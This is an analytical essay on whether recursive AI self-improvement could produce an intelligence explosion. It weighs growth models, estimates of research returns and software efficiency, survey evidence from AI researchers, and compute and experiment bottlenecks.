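For technology to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that each doubling of research effort brings r = λ/β doublings of A. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing how often efficiency and research effort have doubled in the past. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for dA/dt. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, but their values differ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

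Moore's law, the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, easily satisfies the condition for acceleration. In 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, which gives an r of roughly 5. Chips didn't do the research, so the doublings didn't speed up. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, their growing numbers would have far outweighed their falling productivity.

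If λ is 1, an r of 5 means that β is 0.2. Research productivity then falls by 13% with each doubling of A, and after ten doublings the compounding that Thorstad warns about has reduced it to a quarter of its original level. But by then there is 1,024 times as much research labour, so the growth rate is 256 times what it was at the start. If β were 1.2 instead, productivity would fall to about 1/4,100 of its original level, and the growth rate would fall to a quarter of its original value. A sceptic therefore needs to show that β is above λ, not just above 0.

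### More designers or better ones?

In this model, the machines become more numerous or faster, but their work does not get more intelligent. Ord says the model describes an explosion of labour, not really one of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would if that were more productive.

This makes the model less relevant to Good's argument, which is about better designers, but it helps with the problem of scale. The condition λ > β would mean little if we could relabel the levels of A at will. We have less freedom to do that when A measures efficiency, because the step L = C·A requires that doubling A doubles the labour.

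That step has its own critics. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, replies to sceptics such as Thorstad. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers, who bring different ideas and training. The commenter also noted that AI systems need exponentially more compute for a linear gain in accuracy.

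The co-author answered that copies can work on different tasks, so they do not have to improve the accuracy of one answer. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies would all start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and have new ones. A laboratory that keeps hiring, by contrast, has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter thought that a few Avas would be fine, but that a large company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots.

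The disagreement can matter even if it is only about degree. Suppose that doubling A multiplies useful labour by 2^γ, where γ is 1 if copies are as good as new researchers and lower if they are not. Progress accelerates only if γλ is greater than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, r is 1.33 and progress accelerates when γ is 1. If γ is 0.7, γλ is only 0.56 and progress slows. We can't estimate γ from data on human researchers, because nobody has ever staffed a laboratory with copies of one person.

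### Acceleration and speed

The size of λ − β determines how quickly the doubling times shorten. Every time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last. If λ − β is 0.1, this factor is about 0.933, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by one of 11.2 months, then one of 10.4, and so on. All the doublings together take 12/(1 − 0.933), or about 179 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the model. The table compares this with other values of λ − β, with all times in months.

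| λ − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Limit of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 40 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 90 | 179 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 | none |
| −0.1 | 12 | 15.8 | 22.4 | 167 | none |

With a value of 0.5, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in three years and four months, and half of the ten doublings happen in the last six months. With 0.1, progress also accelerates, but the same rise takes seven and a half years, compared with ten years for exponential growth (a value of 0). An observer might not notice this acceleration for a long time. After five years, efficiency would be 59 times its starting level with 0.1, 32 times with 0 and 21 times with −0.1. In all three cases, the lengths of the first and second doublings would differ by less than a month.

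Growth that slows down can also be faster for years than growth that accelerates. Suppose λ − β is −0.1, but a laboratory with more compute completes its first doubling in three months. Its first ten doublings take 42 months, less than half as long as in the accelerating case, where λ − β is 0.1. This faster start requires four times the compute if λ is 1 and 16 times if λ is 0.5.

Knowing r is therefore not enough to predict the speed. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and the limit is 41 months away. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is again 2, but λ − β is only 0.1 and the limit is 179 months away. If r is above 1, we know the direction in which the growth rate changes, but we also need λ − β and the present growth rate to estimate dates.

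Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He considers the model useful if it fits a large part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives, even though something must stop the rise before the limit. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 paper that fitted accelerating growth to the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Population kept growing fast for some years, reaching 4 billion by 1975, but then growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. AI progress may depart from the curve even earlier if compute runs short or if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

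### What growth economics can add

Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch, criticised Thorstad in the comments on Harris's summary. He argued that growth can become hyperbolic even when the returns to innovation diminish strongly, and cited a review of economic models. In that review, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider an economy in which AI can replace human workers. With the letters changed to match Jones's, output is Y = A·K^α, where K is capital, including the computers that run artificial workers, and α measures how much output rises with capital. Technology advances as it does in Jones's equation, with research spending in place of researchers. Growth is then hyperbolic if

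λ/β + α > 1

To see why, suppose output rises by 1% and people invest the same share of it as before. Capital then rises by 1%, which adds α% to output. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually adds λ/β% to output through better technology. If the two additions total more than 1%, each increase in output leads to a larger one.

Economists often assume that α is about 1, since a country that duplicated all its factories and workers should produce twice as much. In that case, any positive value of λ/β is enough for hyperbolic growth. The estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply a λ/β of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole, and Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth is then hyperbolic even if α is as low as 0.68. They accept the evidence that Thorstad relies on, but in their model even a steep decline in research productivity does not prevent acceleration.

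But α is in the condition only because the economy can build more factories and computers. A laboratory that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips needs λ/β to exceed 1. With a ratio of 0.32, its progress would slow down. Sevilla's objection therefore shows that falling research productivity does not rule out explosive growth, but it does not show that software alone can produce it. To judge whether it can, we would need to know whether r for AI software is closer to the 5 of Moore's law or to the 0.32 of the whole economy.

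Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He counts them as one of five reasons for doubt and asks for a strong positive argument that outweighs all five. This is fair, but it makes his point about ideas more modest than the fishing example suggests. If β is above 0 for nearly every field, including ones with an r of 5, then learning that it is above 0 for AI should hardly change our view of how likely an explosion is.

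He also accused Sevilla of confusing accelerating growth, where the growth rate keeps rising, with accelerated growth, where it has jumped to a higher level. China's growth of 10% a year in the 2000s, which Sevilla had mentioned, was fast but roughly exponential. The distinction is correct, though some who believe in a singularity would accept a jump as one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, suggested defining a singularity as an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. A constant growth rate of 26% a year would meet that definition.

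Harris had a different reason to doubt that the review answers Thorstad. The review's main argument is that AI could do most of the work people do today, but an economy of human-level machines might grow very fast without containing anything much smarter than a human. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, saw no real distinction between an economic and a technological singularity, because economists regard innovation as the main cause of long-term growth. Harris's objection seems right to me about intelligence, since output can rise simply because there are more workers.

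### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same two forces in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad reports it, Bostrom's formula is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An explosion results if optimisation power is high and recalcitrance stays low.

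If a machine's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence) is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort per unit. In one version of his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit a case in which human designers, who could double the system's intelligence every 18 months by themselves, keep working at a constant rate and the machine initially contributes as much as they do.

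Bostrom's assumption is less extravagant than it sounds when put in Jones's terms. In his model, the effort needed for one more unit of A is proportional to A^(β−1), which is constant if β is 1 and falls as 1/A if β is 0. Bostrom assumes the second case, in which a given effort always brings the same percentage improvement. This is still optimistic, since it means that ideas never become harder to find in the sense that Bloom and colleagues use.

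Bostrom's evidence is Moore's law. If roughly constant effort doubled computer capacity every 18 months, then recalcitrance fell in just the way he assumes. Thorstad objects that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence did not double whenever the number of transistors did. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance was increasing.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition of recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit. Doubling the number of transistors took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If we measure hardware in transistors, its recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumes. It rose only if we count each doubling as one unit. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his other, much better objection, that intelligence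 does not rise in proportion to transistors. Bostrom would need a measure of intelligence to answer it.

Bostrom gives five further reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could quickly improve the first working simulation of a brain, that a system could absorb a huge library, and that laboratories could run a system on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why such improvements should continue all the way to superintelligence. The Library of Congress, for example, is already available to humanity and has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that only one clever insight might be missing, or that machines might improve rapidly once their general reasoning is good enough for them to work on themselves. Thorstad says that these two suggestions merely restate the hope of an explosion, and they do add very little evidence about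 recalcitrance.

### Yudkowsky and human evolution

If a machine uses its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms, how much additional intelligence does it gain to invest in the next round? In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this the key question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, but says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy.

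In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. At the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not arrived late. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in both cases, but the late neutrons make the average round longer, so the strength of the feedback does not by itself determine the speed here either.

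Yudkowsky describes three positions on what k might be for machine intelligence. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns are logarithmic, meaning that each further gain takes a fixed multiple of the work that the last one took. If a machine puts an amount of work w into improving itself, it gains log(w), and if it adds that gain to its work, it gets log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915 and then hardly moves. The gain also levels off if the machine multiplies its work by the gain instead of adding it, which may better describe a machine that has become more efficient. In that case the gain goes from 6.9 to 8.8 to 9.1 and approaches a limit of about 9.12.

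In the "intelligence combustion" view, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown about exponentially for decades. On this view, machines would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single machine would matter much.

Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion", with k far above 1, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, a smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more work, the later step should have taken far longer. He adds that humans developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could improve the equivalents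 of both, so its growth should be much faster than ours.

He calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, before a longer treatment that reaches roughly the same conclusion. The summary does have gaps. It compares lengths of time, but how much selection can change in a million years also depends on population size and how strongly intelligence affects survival. It covers only two steps, and nobody can say whether they were equally large. As with Good's argument from evolution, a step that was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom's objection to that argument also applies here, since we could only have observed a history in which the last step succeeded.

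Even without these gaps, the evidence would concern only one of the two forces, the difficulty of finding improvements. It can't show how much a better designer helps with further design, because a cleverer *Homo erectus* did not make natural selection any better at designing brains. At most, the record suggests that improvements did not become drastically harder to find on the way to the human level. This counts against the fizzle, at least over that range, but we can infer little from it about how hard improvements are to find above the human level, where the explosion is supposed to happen.

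Population growth also weakens the argument from unimproved brains. Humans could not upgrade their neurons, but their numbers grew enormously, and in Jones's model this increase sustained technological growth while ideas became harder to find. A machine on fixed hardware would have to replace that growing population with its own gains in efficiency, and whether it could again depends on whether λ is greater than β.

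## Are the measured returns high enough for improvement to sustain itself?

On fixed hardware, better software can keep speeding up its own improvement only if the returns ratio r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency. Economists estimate r for AI software by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, over a period when both grew steadily. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If research input also triples, r is 1.

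Both growth rates are hard to measure, and most estimates of r for AI are so close to 1 that an error in either rate could change the answer.

### How fast is software becoming more efficient?

Researchers cannot observe the efficiency of AI software directly, so they usually work out how much better models have become, subtract the part that additional compute explains, and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way economists infer technological progress from the growth that additional workers and machines cannot explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore distorts the efficiency estimate, and outsiders have had little reliable data on the compute behind leading models since 2024.

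The estimates also count different things. The table gives six estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues or by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column shows what r would be if research input grew about 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's main figure for that growth.

| What counts as efficiency | Growth per year | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
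| Compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| All software improvements together, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.46 |
| All software improvements together, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.68 |

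The figure for science questions comes from the prices of models that anyone can download, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Raw prices for a given level of performance have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test. But those declines partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and companies learning to spend more on training to lower running costs.

The lowest figure comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain that did not depend on scale.

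This result matters especially for a software intelligence explosion, because past efficiency gains may have depended on compute growing at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Another explanation they suggest is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. If so, laboratories whose compute stopped growing might still find other kinds of improvements.

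### How fast is research effort growing?

The simplest measure of research effort is the number of staff. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the combined staff of the leading laboratories grew at a similar rate. But not all of these employees do research. Across the sector, the number of research and engineering staff grew by only about 23% a year. This may be the relevant input, because laboratories learn from one another. If it is, Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency growth (2.5-fold a year) implies an r above 4.

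Research also uses compute, which has grown faster than staff. Tadepalli cites a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that gives compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and staff a weight of one third. The combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing by this rate instead of by staff growth alone lowers r from 1.07, just above the threshold, to 0.80, clearly below it.

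Weighting inputs by spending makes sense if laboratories divide their budgets well, since they would then spend most on what contributes most. But they don't publish the share that goes to each input, and those shares can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Most published central estimates of r are nevertheless fairly close together. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. In a 2025 report for Forethought Research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the growth of research inputs in several fields with how often efficiency had doubled, and estimated r at 1 to 4. They measured efficiency by the compute needed for training and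 assumed that AI had already taken over all AI research.

If that premise holds, an r in this range could greatly speed up progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed there after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That timetable also depends on the starting pace and on λ − β.

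### When machines can do only part of the research

All these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is hard to believe. A thousand students can run many experiments, but if none of them would think of the one that matters, or recognise its importance, adding another thousand students may not help. The same could be true of copies of a mediocre AI system.

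Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, each of which AI either can or cannot do. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both rise with the level of technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c·A^η

A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% and raises efficiency by η%. Research requires all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The parameter σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well one task can substitute for another, and a value of 0 means it can't substitute at all.

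For improvement to sustain itself, AI must both become more efficient and be able to do more of the research tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and unlimited compute, and AI can do 90% of the tasks. The humans can all move to the remaining 10% and do those tasks ten times as fast. If σ is 0, research speeds up at most tenfold, however efficient the AI becomes. At Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, research can speed up about 370-fold, but no further until AI can do more of the tasks.

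Now suppose that AI can do almost everything, but the available compute supplies only as much work as 200 people would do. The laboratory then has the equivalent of 300 researchers at most. Making AI capable of further tasks spreads the same compute over more tasks and adds no labour.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore has two conditions:

r_E = λη/β > 1 (efficiency)

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1 (capability)

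In the long run, the smaller of two ratios determines whether progress accelerates. The efficiency ratio r_E is the usual returns ratio, applied to the compute needed to run AI systems rather than train them. The capability ratio r_C is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07, which is an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 divided by a research growth rate of 0.86, both in natural log units per year. Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. He uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he infers that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires humans. The horizon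 has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more training compute. From these figures, he estimates r_C at 3.45.

The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, those longer than four hours for which METR has measured human completion times. The longest took 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes all 27 tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30% and r_C to about 1.4. That would still meet the condition, but the estimate assumes that the same pattern continues for research projects, which can last for weeks or months.

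Both ratios are highly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges intended to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, the capability condition alone in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

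His estimate of that rate is a weighted average of the first four figures in the table above, with half the weight on the cost of running models. Equal weights would lower r_E to 0.92, and leaving out the figure for improvements that help at any scale would raise it to about 1.26. His range for efficiency growth, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, excludes both the lowest and highest figures in the table. The efficiency condition fails by a wide margin if only improvements that help at any scale count when hardware is fixed, a possibility the simulation barely covers.

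The model includes only the compute used to run artificial researchers. It omits the compute that laboratories need for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion. It also excludes full automation, because α approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The problem of the first-year students also arises within a single task, because the model treats outstanding work as equivalent to adequate work produced at a lower cost. If an AI system became much better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at the task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model omits an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is arguably closer to what Good had in mind.

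### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback could already sustain itself with the present division of labour between humans and machines. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort leads to better algorithms. This loop is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

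The calculation sets the return to research, r, at 1 because efficiency and research input both seem to have roughly tripled each year. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, to measure capability. The past relationship between ECI and compute gives about 6.5 for the third term. For improvement to sustain itself, the middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

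Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet established that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

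The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people often misjudge their own productivity and engineers' labour is only part of what research requires. But a recent rise may not show up in an average over 16 points. If the first eight points made engineers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight a further 3.33 times as productive, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 16% per point, just above the threshold.

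The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough.

A calculation from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite is less favourable to an explosion. The estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about as much to a laboratory as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. One point therefore raises total research effort by this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For one point to add 15% to research effort, about half of all research spending would have to go on running AI researchers at the 30% estimate, and practically all of it at the 15% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues consider these estimates out of date, but the calculation shows that a much more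 capable system may add little to total effort if most of the budget goes on other things.

More direct signs of acceleration are mixed. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days from 2023. But laboratories were also adding staff and compute quickly, so we can't attribute this speedup to AI's contribution. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

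Failures on harder research tasks also suggest that people are still an important bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. It concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

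### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who build these systems know things that aren't in the published data, so their opinions are also useful evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Almost all accepted that AI systems could come to improve themselves, but in 16 interviews they cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. They mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

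Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for machines. Two thought that machines could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. More copies of such a machine would mostly produce more ideas to sort through.

Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One explanation is that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But some interviewees pointed out that people who already believe in that path are more likely to join these companies, which also have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics are biased too, since their profession rewards criticism and some fear that talk of an intelligence explosion will make them look like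 cranks.

These opinions are therefore better evidence about where bottlenecks might appear than about whether r is above 1. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed are not a random sample. The interviews also took place before AI systems took over most of the coding at some laboratories in 2026. Forecasters in a METR study published in August 2025 answered a more precise question. They estimated the chance that effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records.

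### What a finite record can show

Even a perfect measurement of past returns would not settle whether improvement will explode. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers models of the form dA/dt = f(A), where the rate of improvement depends on A, the level already reached. Whether A becomes infinite in finite time depends on f at every level, including levels no system has yet reached. Growth can be slow over one range of levels and much faster over a later one.

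Suppose dA/dt equals A^1.1 as A rises from 1 to 100, after which the exponent drops to 0.9. An observer who measured A up to 100 would find its proportional growth rate rising, but A would never become infinite. Now suppose the exponent is 0.9 up to 100 and 1.1 after that, with no jump in dA/dt at the change. The observer would find the proportional growth rate falling for the roughly six years A takes to reach 100, yet A would become infinite about 16 years later.

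Cunningham and colleagues describe a realistic way for high returns to end. If training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second, then making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. Someone who measured returns during the first improvement would find them high, but could infer little about the next improvement unless they knew that AI was leaving the first process unchanged.

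Growth can accelerate dramatically without becoming infinite at any date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but would always remain finite. A test for infinite growth could therefore give a negative result for a process that most people would call an explosion.

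Measurement error makes forecasting harder still, because small differences near the threshold lead to very different long-run behaviour. In Tadepalli's main estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. In his model, if the true figure were below 2.36-fold, r_E would be below 1 and progress would eventually slow down. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by far more than the gap between those two figures.

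Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He recommends also tracking how the returns change over time and how far laboratories can shorten each round of improvement. The 9% gain per ECI point is a single average over more than a year of releases, so it can't show a trend. Separate estimates for each new model would show whether the gain is rising towards 15%, especially if laboratories measured research output instead of asking their engineers how productive they feel.

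## Do hardware, experiments and physical limits stop the sequence?

A machine with excellent ideas for its successor still needs chips to act on them. AI laboratories use chips for three purposes. Training compute produces the new model. Experimental compute tests ideas, usually on smaller models. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute.

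If a laboratory lacks training compute, it cannot turn its design into a working machine. A better designer helps little unless it finds a design that needs less training. If the laboratory lacks compute for experiments, the machine can have a hundred promising designs but no way to tell which ones work. Insight helps more here, because a designer who can rule out 90 of them by thinking needs to test only ten. If the laboratory lacks inference compute, it can run only a few artificial researchers, or has to run them slowly. The next machine may be just as good, but it will arrive later.

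A laboratory can move chips from one use to another, within limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. By giving up experiments, the company could have made its final runs ten times larger, but only once, and it would have had to largely guess at the design.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

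Some economists and AI researchers expect a shortage of experiments to stop a software intelligence explosion, however many artificial researchers a laboratory can run. Others reply that researchers who think harder can choose better experiments, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. They disagree about the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and labour. σ is the percentage by which a laboratory's ratio of compute to labour rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. (Tadepalli uses the same letter for substitution between research tasks.) If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort even with unlimited thinking.

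In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace human researchers in a laboratory whose hardware stays fixed. The table gives their conditions for explosive growth in algorithm quality, in the notation of Jones's equation, where s is the weight of compute in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
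|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − s)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the returns ratio r to exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, r must exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as research advances. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without machines, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

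The estimate of σ is based on how much more compute per employee AI companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and wages came from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. The price of compute came from the cost of renting chips.

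Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily substitute for each other. Their alternative estimate is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The estimates disagree because they count compute differently. The baseline counts the raw amount of computation, while the alternative counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its leading models. Suppose that compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using four times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2. But if the laboratory's leading models have also become four times as large, an experiment at full scale costs twice as much as before, and each researcher still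 runs the same number of them. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0, because the price doubled and the ratio of experiments to researchers did not change. The right estimate therefore depends on whether researchers need more computation or more experiments at the scale of the leading models.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. This counts against the baseline. But the alternative rests on very poor data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate can reflect only changes in staff and prices. They warn that the estimate "could be badly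 wrong" if the real ratio changed a lot. The estimate of 90% for experiments and 10% for final training runs, also for OpenAI in 2024, implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it.

The baseline estimate of σ is also less certain than it looks. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute in another way. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. A value below 1 means there is a limit to how far labour alone can raise research effort, but if σ is just below 1, that limit would matter only in the very long run. If compute and labour start with equal weights, unlimited labour can raise research effort more than 250-fold when σ is 0.89, but only twofold when σ is 0.5.

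One reply to the pessimistic estimate is that laboratories don't need full-size experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu answer that this doesn't affect their conditions if the factor stays at a thousand. It would if better designers could keep learning the same things from ever smaller models. They probably could to some extent, but they couldn't use small models to study effects that appear only in large ones, and much of the measured progress in algorithms has come from improvements that help more at larger scales.

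Another reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs. According to Whitfill and Wu, this does not increase the number of experiments that can be run at the scale of the leading models, because the same algorithms raise the effective size of those models by the same factor. The reply is stronger if the machine can learn what it needs from experiments at last year's scale.

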